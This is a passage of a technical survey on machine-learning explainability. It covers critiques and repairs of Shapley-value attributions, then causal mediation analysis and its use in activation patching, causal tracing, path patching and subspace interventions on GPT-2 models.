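The weighted changes cancel, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0. The same calculation gives about 0.08 for x2 and −0.5 for x3, although neither can change the prediction while x1 = 1.

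The example was designed to produce this cancellation, which depends on the class labels. If classes 4 and 7 are renamed 2 and 3, the scores become 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, and x1 ranks first, even though the classifier still separates the same inputs. Averaging labels makes little sense if they are only names, so the example is strongest as an objection to applying SHAP to raw class numbers. Most of the later examples do not have this weakness. Létoffé and colleagues describe models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one without sudden jumps, for which the scores fail in the same way. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

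How often this happens depends on how one counts. Marques-Silva's 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* reports results for all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four variables. In 61.7 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature has the highest score for at least one input in 1.9 percent of the functions, but in only 1,664 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about 0.16 percent. Functions that people train on real data are not a random sample of all possible functions, so none of these percentages is an error rate for SHAP in use.

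Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one, and their examples prove that Shapley values can be misleading in this sense. But the score of −0.5 for x3 correctly measures something else, which is how much learning that x3 = 2 changes the expected output, averaged over different states of knowledge about the other features. Someone who did not know x1, for example, would lower her estimate of the output on learning that x3 = 2. The null-player axiom doesn't apply to x3, because it guarantees a score of zero only for features that change nothing in any coalition. The examples refute the common reading of a Shapley value as a measure of whether a feature matters to a particular prediction.

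### Repairs and narrower claims

The same critics have proposed a fix that keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. The idea comes from measures of voting power, in which a voter gets credit for turning losing coalitions into winning ones. With this value function, irrelevant features always get a score of 0. In the three-feature classifier, every set that includes x1 has value 1 and every other set has value 0, so x1 gets a score of 1 and the other features get 0.

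Nobody can check every possible input to a large model for counterexamples, so the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. A set of features passes if the sample contains no counterexample. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanations may not fully match the model. They compared nuSHAP's five top-ranked features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census data and 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe these results as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. Low overlap also does not show which tool is wrong, because the two measure different things.

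The repair also has drawbacks. A corrected score doesn't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down, or how far. When the output is a number, the user must decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Corrected scores add up to 1 instead of to a difference in outputs, so they are not complete in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, and the theorem does not apply to them. But the rejected applicant still would not learn whether to raise or lower any feature.

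Other researchers keep the payoffs and relax the axioms. Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019 to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives up symmetry, and a column that only duplicates its cause then gets zero credit. Il Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2025 for wider families of such allocations. In the loan example, income gets between 20 and 40 depending on how the two orders are weighted, and the answer of 30 comes from weighting them equally. The freedom to choose the weights helps someone who knows the causal structure, but it gives someone who doesn't more ways to get the answer she prefers. Kumar and colleagues count this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

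A more modest defence is that Shapley values are sound if people use them only to divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Given a stated value function and baseline, they do this by a rule with known properties. For a linear model under the interventional version, a feature's share is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is easy to interpret and predicts the effect of changing the feature. None of the critiques contradicts this. Marques-Silva himself says that the theory of Shapley values is correct and blames the value function. The defence is weaker for a deep network, where the share is still well defined but has no such simple connection to how the output would change if the feature changed. Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence, which cites SHAP's role in published discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025,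 but citations show only how many people use a method.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Shapley values might still help people in practice, whatever their theoretical faults. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI stands for explainable AI), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto. They compared eight value functions on five datasets about financial, health and other risks, including real transactions. They trained the same kind of fast estimator for each value function so that software differences wouldn't affect the comparison.

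Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case they saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of Shapley values with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Each participant saw different versions in random order without being told which was which.

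The results below are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the odds were the same as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across participants' ratings.

| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| With averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniformly at random | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| From the data, together (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
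| From the data, each separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| From altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| From cases with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Several made people more confident. The conditional version had the largest effect, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 percent. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. The choice of value function also affected how clear people found the explanations. They found them clearest when each absent feature was drawn separately, even though this method ignores every correlation in the data.

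The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the best version, the standard error implies a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, which is compatible with a moderate benefit or some harm. Accuracy depended far more on the model's errors. Participants decided wrongly more often when the model's score was further from the truth.

Developers usually choose between attribution methods with automatic tests, which are cheaper than studies with people. One such test removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another checks whether a few features receive most of the credit, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to follow. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that better results on these tests were not associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence, and that participants were less confident when a few features received most of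 the credit. They studied only tabular data and note that the results may differ for images and language.

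## Causal mediation analysis and the practice of activation patching

Shapley values assign credit to a model's inputs. To study what happens between input and output, researchers turned to mediation analysis, which grew out of path diagrams. The geneticist Sewall Wright began using path diagrams around 1918 to study questions such as how much heredity and environment each contribute to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Each arrow in a diagram represents a direct influence and has a coefficient. Multiplying the coefficients along a chain of arrows gives the influence along that chain.

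Psychologists later used the same arithmetic. In 1986 Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a procedure that became standard in their field. For a treatment X, a mediator M and an outcome Y, it fits three regressions (leaving out constants and error terms):

M = aX

Y = cX

Y = c′X + bM

Baron and Kenny counted M as a mediator if X predicts Y (with coefficient c), X predicts M (coefficient a), M predicts Y when X is held fixed (coefficient b), and the coefficient on X shrinks from c to c′ when M is added to the regression. The direct effect is c′, the indirect effect is a × b, and the two add up to c.

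This procedure can miss real mediation. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) discusses a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled, taking the pill would not predict thrombosis, and the procedure would stop at its first condition.

The arithmetic also requires a linear system. If a drug works better in combination with aspirin, its direct effect depends on how much aspirin the patient takes, so no single c′ describes it. The indirect effect was even harder to define. A researcher can isolate the direct effect by holding the mediator constant, but there is no variable she can hold constant to block the direct path. Only a year earlier, Pearl had treated the indirect effect as having no operational meaning.

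### Definitions that do not depend on a regression

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland solved this problem in 1992 by using counterfactuals about the same person under different conditions. Pearl then worked out the definitions for causal graphs, the modern form of Wright's diagrams.

Let x* be the reference condition (no drug) and x the new condition (the drug). M(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take under x, and Y(x, m) is her outcome under x if she takes amount m.

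| Effect | Definition | In the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Give the drug and let patients take aspirin as they like |
| Controlled direct | Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m) | Give the drug, with everyone's aspirin fixed at m |
| Natural direct | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Give the drug, but keep each patient's aspirin at her untreated level |
| Indirect (Pearl) | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Withhold the drug, but give each patient the aspirin she would have taken on it |
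| Total indirect (Robins and Greenland) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) | Give the drug, and compare the aspirin she takes on it with her untreated level |

For a population, each effect is an average over people. The definitions do not use regression coefficients, so they apply to any system, linear or not. In Pearl's indirect effect, the drug is withheld so that it cannot act directly, and only the aspirin changes.

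Suppose that 20 percent of untreated patients and 70 percent of treated patients take aspirin, and that patients who take it are otherwise like those who don't. The patients' recovery rates are as follows.

| | Without aspirin | With aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 30% | 40% |
| With the drug | 50% | 80% |

The drug raises recovery from 32 to 71 percent, a total effect of 39 points. With aspirin use kept at 20 percent, the drug adds 24 points, which is the natural direct effect. Raising aspirin use from 20 to 70 percent adds 5 points among patients without the drug (Pearl's indirect effect) and 15 among patients with it (the total indirect effect). Only the total indirect effect, added to the natural direct effect, gives the full 39 points. The 10-point difference between the two indirect effects is an interaction effect, since aspirin helps more when the patient also takes the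 drug.

Authors use "natural indirect effect" for both quantities. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a paper on information theory that shares Pearl's title, uses it for Pearl's version. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses it for Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect, and states that Pearl adopted their definitions. Pearl did adopt their definition of the direct effect, but his formula for the indirect effect differs from their total indirect effect. From here on, "indirect effect" means Pearl's quantity, and "total indirect effect" means Robins and Greenland's.

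Each quantity is useful for a different decision. Pearl imagines a manufacturer who wants to eliminate a drug's side effect, headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. In the example, the drug without that side effect would keep 24 of its 39 points and lose 15, the total indirect effect.

### What human studies have to assume

The recovery rates above measure the effect of aspirin only if no unmeasured factor influences both aspirin use and recovery. If sicker patients take more aspirin, comparing takers with non-takers mixes the effect of aspirin with the effect of being sicker. Mediation studies require that there be no unmeasured confounding in three relationships: treatment and outcome, treatment and mediator, and mediator and outcome. Randomising the drug prevents confounding in the two that involve treatment, but the third can still be confounded because patients choose whether to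 take aspirin.

A trial that also randomised the aspirin would measure controlled direct effects, but natural effects depend on how much aspirin each patient would have taken in the other condition. Robins and Greenland pointed out that learning this would require testing the same patients both with and without the drug, which is seldom possible.

Pearl showed that an independence assumption can take the place of the second test. Let W be a set of background variables that neither the drug nor the aspirin affects. Among patients with the same W, the outcome a patient would have at any given combination of drug and aspirin must be unrelated to the amount of aspirin she would take in the reference condition:

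Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x*) | W.

This assumption is demanding because it concerns one patient in two conditions that cannot both occur. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) raises the related objection that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if someone can explain how to carry out the intervention in practice.

Both problems largely disappear in a neural network. A researcher runs the model on input x and records the activation M(x). She then runs the model on x* and inserts the recorded activation, which gives her Y(x*, M(x)). No hidden common cause can bias the result, because she sets the activation herself. She also doesn't need Pearl's independence assumption, because she can observe the same model in both conditions. When Vig and colleagues submitted their study to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a reviewer objected that they had not stated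 the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. That assumption is unnecessary for measuring the effect of replacing one activation on one prompt.

Activation patching also assumes that the two inputs differ only in the respect under study, that the prompts are representative of the behaviour, and that the activation corresponds to something meaningful.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In their experiments with neurons, Vig and colleagues used 2,873 prompts, which combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. As before, they replaced professions stereotyped as female, such as "nurse", with "man", and they replaced those stereotyped as male, such as "doctor", with "woman". The outcome was again the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. The mediator was a neuron, or a set of neurons, at the position of the profession word.

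To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used two existing collections of sentences, Winobias and Winogender, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the change in the relative probability of the two continuations. To find a head's indirect effect, they left "she" in place but gave the head the attention weights it has when the pronoun is "he".

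The experiments used five versions of GPT-2 and a copy of the small version with random weights. The table gives the total effects as proportional changes, so 0.25 means the ratio rose by 25 percent on average.

| Dataset | Random | Distilled | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winobias | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Winogender | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
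| Professions | 0.12 | 130.9 | 112.3 | 115.9 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues concluded that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The first two datasets mostly support this, but the professions dataset shows no steady trend. Its figures are also hard to interpret because each is an average of ratios, and a prompt whose ratio is close to zero before the swap can change that average enormously. Still, the logarithm of the effect correlated moderately, at 0.35 to 0.45, with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

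The indirect effects were concentrated in a few of the small model's 144 attention heads. Vig and colleagues selected heads one at a time, each time adding the one that most increased the joint indirect effect. On Winobias, ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. The random network had no such concentration. The other 134 heads in the small model may still have effects that cancel out. Some heads seemed to have specialised roles. In one example, a head put most of its attention on the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, another on the words just after that candidate, and a third on the other candidate.

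Changing 4 percent of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and most of that 4 percent were in the embedding and the first layer. This result is less informative than the one for heads. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word in the prompt, so it was certain to produce the full effect. The experiment does show that changing a small part of the embedding produces most of the effect.

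Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of the top heads added up to something close to the total effect. This surprised them because the model is nonlinear, so interactions could have made the sum larger or smaller than the total.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Researchers now call this technique activation patching: replacing an activation with the one that the same part of the model produced on another input, and measuring the change in output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied a version of it to factual knowledge, citing both Pearl and Vig and colleagues. They called their version causal tracing. It requires three runs of the model:

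1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model is likely to give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one position in the text.

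The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. This matches Pearl's formula, with the corrupted prompt as the reference condition.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Corruption lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. They also found large effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which were unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The effects of states in different layers do not add up to the total, because the residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next.

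The researchers restored the outputs of feed-forward networks and attention separately at the subject's last token to find out which were responsible. Restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. In a further test, they restored a state but held the feed-forward networks at that position at their corrupted outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had little effect, so the influence of those states had depended on later feed-forward networks. Freezing attention the same way produced no comparable change.

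Meng and colleagues hypothesised that feed-forward networks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They tested this by editing the weights of one such network to insert a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8 percent of the time. But fine-tuning a single layer (training it further on the new fact) achieved 99.6 percent, so a model can learn to give an answer without an edit guided by causal tracing. Mueller and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who found that the locations identified by causal methods are not always the best ones to edit. Successful editing shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the model had stored the fact there.

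A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction by inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. For the same pair of prompts, restoring a clean activation measures the indirect effect of going from corrupted to clean, while inserting a corrupted one measures the total indirect effect. In the aspirin example, the two effects were 5 and 15. Two researchers who patch the same activation in different directions can therefore get different numbers without either being wrong.

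### Following single paths through the network

An activation can influence the output by many routes, and ordinary patching changes all of them at once. Pearl had already defined path-specific effects, in which only selected arrows of a graph carry the new value and the rest carry the reference value. Such effects can be non-identifiable in data on people, even without unmeasured confounding, but a researcher can calculate them directly in a neural network.

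Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced one such technique, path patching, which they described as a generalisation of the method of Vig and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples, the model scored the correct name above the other 99.3 percent of the time. This figure compares only the two names. Among all possible next words, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49 percent.

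For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information needed for the task. They then replaced a head's output with its output on the second version, but only along paths that led to a chosen destination without passing through another attention head. This measures how much the head directly influences that destination.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary". These heads, which they called "name movers", put an average of 59 percent of their attention on the indirect object. To check that the heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for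 an average head.

Next, they looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four that steer attention away from the repeated name, "John". These heads depend on others that detect the repetition. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, exclude the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups and accounts for 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a position in the text. Unexpectedly, path patching showed that two heads work against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Path patching also showed that some "backup" heads take over when the researchers disable the name movers, so disabling a part can change the mechanism under study.

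Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. The circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain every part the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain no irrelevant parts (minimality). Their circuit did better than a simpler alternative but failed the most difficult tests. It also explains only the role of attention. They did not intervene on the feed-forward networks in their main experiments, and when they disabled all the feed-forward networks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

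The task is still a common test case, partly because researchers can compare new results with a known circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small succeeds on some prompts and fails on others, and measured an accuracy of 79.7 percent.

### Causal abstraction and other separate origins

Researchers had altered the insides of networks long before Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to them. In the 1980s, some pruned networks until they were small enough to understand. In 2017 and 2018, others forced individual neurons on or off, or changed activations using a probe. None of these studies defined the results of its interventions as direct and indirect effects.

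Causal abstraction also developed largely apart from the mediation literature. It draws on a theory of when one causal model validly simplifies another, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. A researcher first writes a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses as a small causal graph, then matches each variable in the graph to part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. She runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. In the first run, she replaces the activation thought to represent the sum of the first two numbers with its value from the second run, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Repeating it on many pairs of inputs gives an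 accuracy, the proportion of cases in which the network's output matches the prediction.

An interchange intervention is physically the same operation as activation patching, but it tests whether the output changes to the particular answer that the hypothesis predicts, while an indirect effect measures how much the output changes. A part of the model could have a large indirect effect and still fail this test.

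The variable may not correspond to any single neuron. In a later method, distributed alignment search, a researcher trains a transformation of a layer's activations so that the variable lines up with a few of the new axes. She swaps the values on those axes between two inputs, reverses the transformation and runs the rest of the model. She trains the transformation to make these swaps produce the predicted outputs. Mueller and colleagues warn that the search can overfit, and that the trained component might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. The researcher also needs to start with a hypothesis, and she can't tell from a poor result what is wrong with the hypothesis.

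### The framework in 2026

The survey by Mueller and colleagues, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, treats all of this work as a search for mediators. In their account, the indirect effect is the usual measure of a part's importance, and researchers differ mainly in which parts they consider and how they search among them. The survey unifies the work after the fact, and it reports that most studies use their own evaluations and do not share theoretical foundations.

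Researchers also differ in what they put in place of the original activation, and this affects which parts they find:

- An activation from a carefully matched input reveals parts that respond to one specific contrast. To study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", for example, a researcher might swap activations between "The key" and "The keys". This is precise but misses parts that matter to the task and do not respond to that contrast.
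- An average activation, or zero, removes information regardless of its content. This finds more parts, including irrelevant ones. Disabling a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after "The dog", although the neuron has nothing to do with grammar. Zero is also an arbitrary value that a neuron may never normally take, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it.
- Random noise, as in causal tracing, does not require a matched input, but the damage it does has no specific meaning.

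Cost is another constraint. Testing N parts one at a time takes about N runs of the model, and testing every possible combination takes 2^N, the same growth that makes exact Shapley values impractical. Many researchers therefore use a shortcut called attribution patching. If a is the original activation, a′ its replacement and m the measured output, then

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

A single backward pass gives the derivative for every activation, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of parts. The formula assumes that m changes at a constant rate between a and a′, so it fails where the output levels off, as the plain gradient did in the earlier example. Some researchers reduce the error by averaging the derivative over points between a and a′, an idea borrowed from integrated gradients.

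An indirect effect calculated exactly on one prompt may not hold for others. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026) found that the measured effect of a model component varies widely from one input to another, so a result from one prompt is only a single observation of the model's general behaviour.

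## What activation patching leaves out: interactions, redundancy and the choice of variables

Restoring a part means putting its clean activation into a corrupted run, which measures the indirect effect. Removing it means putting its corrupted activation into a clean run, which measures the total indirect effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that in a transformer, as in the aspirin example, the two differ by an interaction effect:

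effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction.

If Y is the model's output, the interaction is

Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, part restored) − Y(clean, part removed) + Y(corrupted).

Suppose two small networks each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and each has two parts that carry the relevant information. In the first network, either part is enough to produce a 1, while the second network needs both.

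| | Either part is enough | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, one part restored | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run, one part removed | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of restoring | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Removing one part at a time makes redundant parts look unimportant, and restoring one part at a time does the same to parts that are jointly necessary. With two parts, each part's Shapley value averages the effects of removing and restoring it, so each gets 1/2 in both networks. This shows that each part matters, but not whether the parts are redundant or jointly necessary.

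Interactions arise in transformers because the residual stream carries information past every component. When a researcher patches one attention head, the rest of the stream keeps its values from the other run, and later layers combine the patched output with those values nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the size of the interaction depends on how much changing the prompt shifts the head's output, how much it shifts everything that bypasses the head, and how nonlinear the rest of the network is between those points. If the rest of the network were linear over that range, the interaction would be zero.

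They ranked every attention head by each effect and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues had done. With three unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. The lowest value, 0.10, came from GPT-2 XL on a task that requires the second year in a range to be later than the first.

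The dependence on similar prompts helps explain why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect in a test where they changed only "she" to "he".

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose weights come from a compiler called Tracr, because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 programs compiled this way, the interaction was practically zero for every part and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so the effects of different variables usually add. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these programs and still fail on a trained model.

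### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the indirect-object circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They measured the correct name's lead, which is the model's score for that name minus its score for the other name. The table shows how much five of the heads contributed to that lead.

| Head | Role | Effect of restoring | Interaction | Effect of removing |
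|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.11 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 |

Head 6 in layer 9 copies the correct name to the output, yet removing it increases the correct name's lead, so someone who relied on removal would conclude that the head harms the task. Removal also hides the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th of 144 heads by the effect of restoring them, but between 15th and 128th by the effect of removing them. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they first disabled the name movers as a group.

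Ranking heads by the effect of restoring them is no better, because it misses a different group. Nine heads help detect the repeated name, and all nine are in the top 26 by removal, but only one is in the top 26 by restoring. The corrupted prompt contains three different names, with no repetition, and the later heads that would use the restored signal are still processing that prompt. These early heads matter only when other heads are active too.

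A negative interaction suggests that something else in the model can compensate for a head, but doesn't identify it. If the four backup heads compensated for the name movers, removing them should have a larger effect once the name movers are disabled. For three of the four, the effect changed by at most 0.02. For another backup head, whose interaction was only −0.07, the effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Researchers have to patch heads in groups to find such relationships, and there are too many groups to test them all.

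The effect of removing a group of heads can also depend on which other heads are still working. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the heads outside the circuit lowered the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. The usual test of faithfulness removes everything outside the circuit and leaves the circuit working, so it measures only the 1.44 drop.

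Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. For a single part, this takes only one patched run in each direction, but interpreting the result is harder. They could match the sign of the interaction to a head's role because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles by hand, which nobody has done for most behaviours of most models.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

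Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that feed-forward networks in the middle layers store facts, and then edited facts there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact and each of several layers, they measured how much tracing at that layer restored the probability of the correct answer, and how well an edit there made the model give a chosen false answer.

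Edits were generally no more successful where tracing had found the fact, though they should have been if editing worked by overwriting a stored fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

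These figures overstate the case a little, because the average edit scored above 96 percent at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, with other measures of success and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than about an additional 3 percent of the variation. It helped most when they made editing resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject's name and training the model to give the true answer anyway.

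Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing may therefore correctly identify where the model carries the information without identifying the best place to change it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) finds that the best edits at random locations can work as well as edits at the locations a method has singled out. Many researchers had checked a proposed location by editing it and watching the behaviour change, but that check is weak unless they also show that edits elsewhere fail.

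### The subspace illusion

A researcher can patch a single direction instead of a whole head or layer. Distributed alignment search, described in the previous section, looks for directions where patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction that the model does not use.

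Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first activation has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on input 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and patches in values from a run on input 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). She patches only along the direction that weights the first two activations equally. Their average is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if she had patched the third activation.

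The patch combines an activation that differs between the runs but cannot affect the output with one that can affect the output but never varies. Neither contributes anything in normal use, but the patch transfers the difference from the first to the second and so opens a dormant pathway.

This can easily happen in feed-forward networks. In GPT-2 small, each one expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so changes to those 3,072 numbers along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues searched the feed-forward network in layer 8, and the residual stream at the same depth, for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in the indirect-object task. The circuit contains no feed-forward networks, but layer 8 lies between the heads that send this information and the name movers that use it.

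| What they patched | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole feed-forward activation slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within it nearly halved the lead. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as real. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of edit Meng and colleagues made. An edit might therefore work by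 activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

Within two months, several of the developers of distributed alignment search replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept much of the data but reject the word "illusion". They argue that real inputs move a layer's activations in some directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part too. They apply the test to the third activation in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, that direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

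This counterexample works only if the vector is left at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as is normal when patching along a direction, it moves the output all the way to 5. But what remains of the misleading direction lies along the same line, so rescaling it also moves the output to 5. We therefore can't use the copying network to tell whether the test separates real directions from illusory ones. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in that network, because rotating the activations would swap the two directions' roles.

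The reply is more persuasive about the experiments. Wu and colleagues see a direction that changes 4.2 percent of answers as a failed search rather than a misleading success. When they repeated the experiment, they could change about 4 percent of answers in the feed-forward network and 70 percent in the residual stream, so their method had already pointed to the right place. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the correct name's lead instead, arguing that several parts often contribute to one signal and that three parts with this much influence would change the answer. Wu and colleagues respond that this measure can exaggerate an effect. If a model's probability for the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the answer stays the same.

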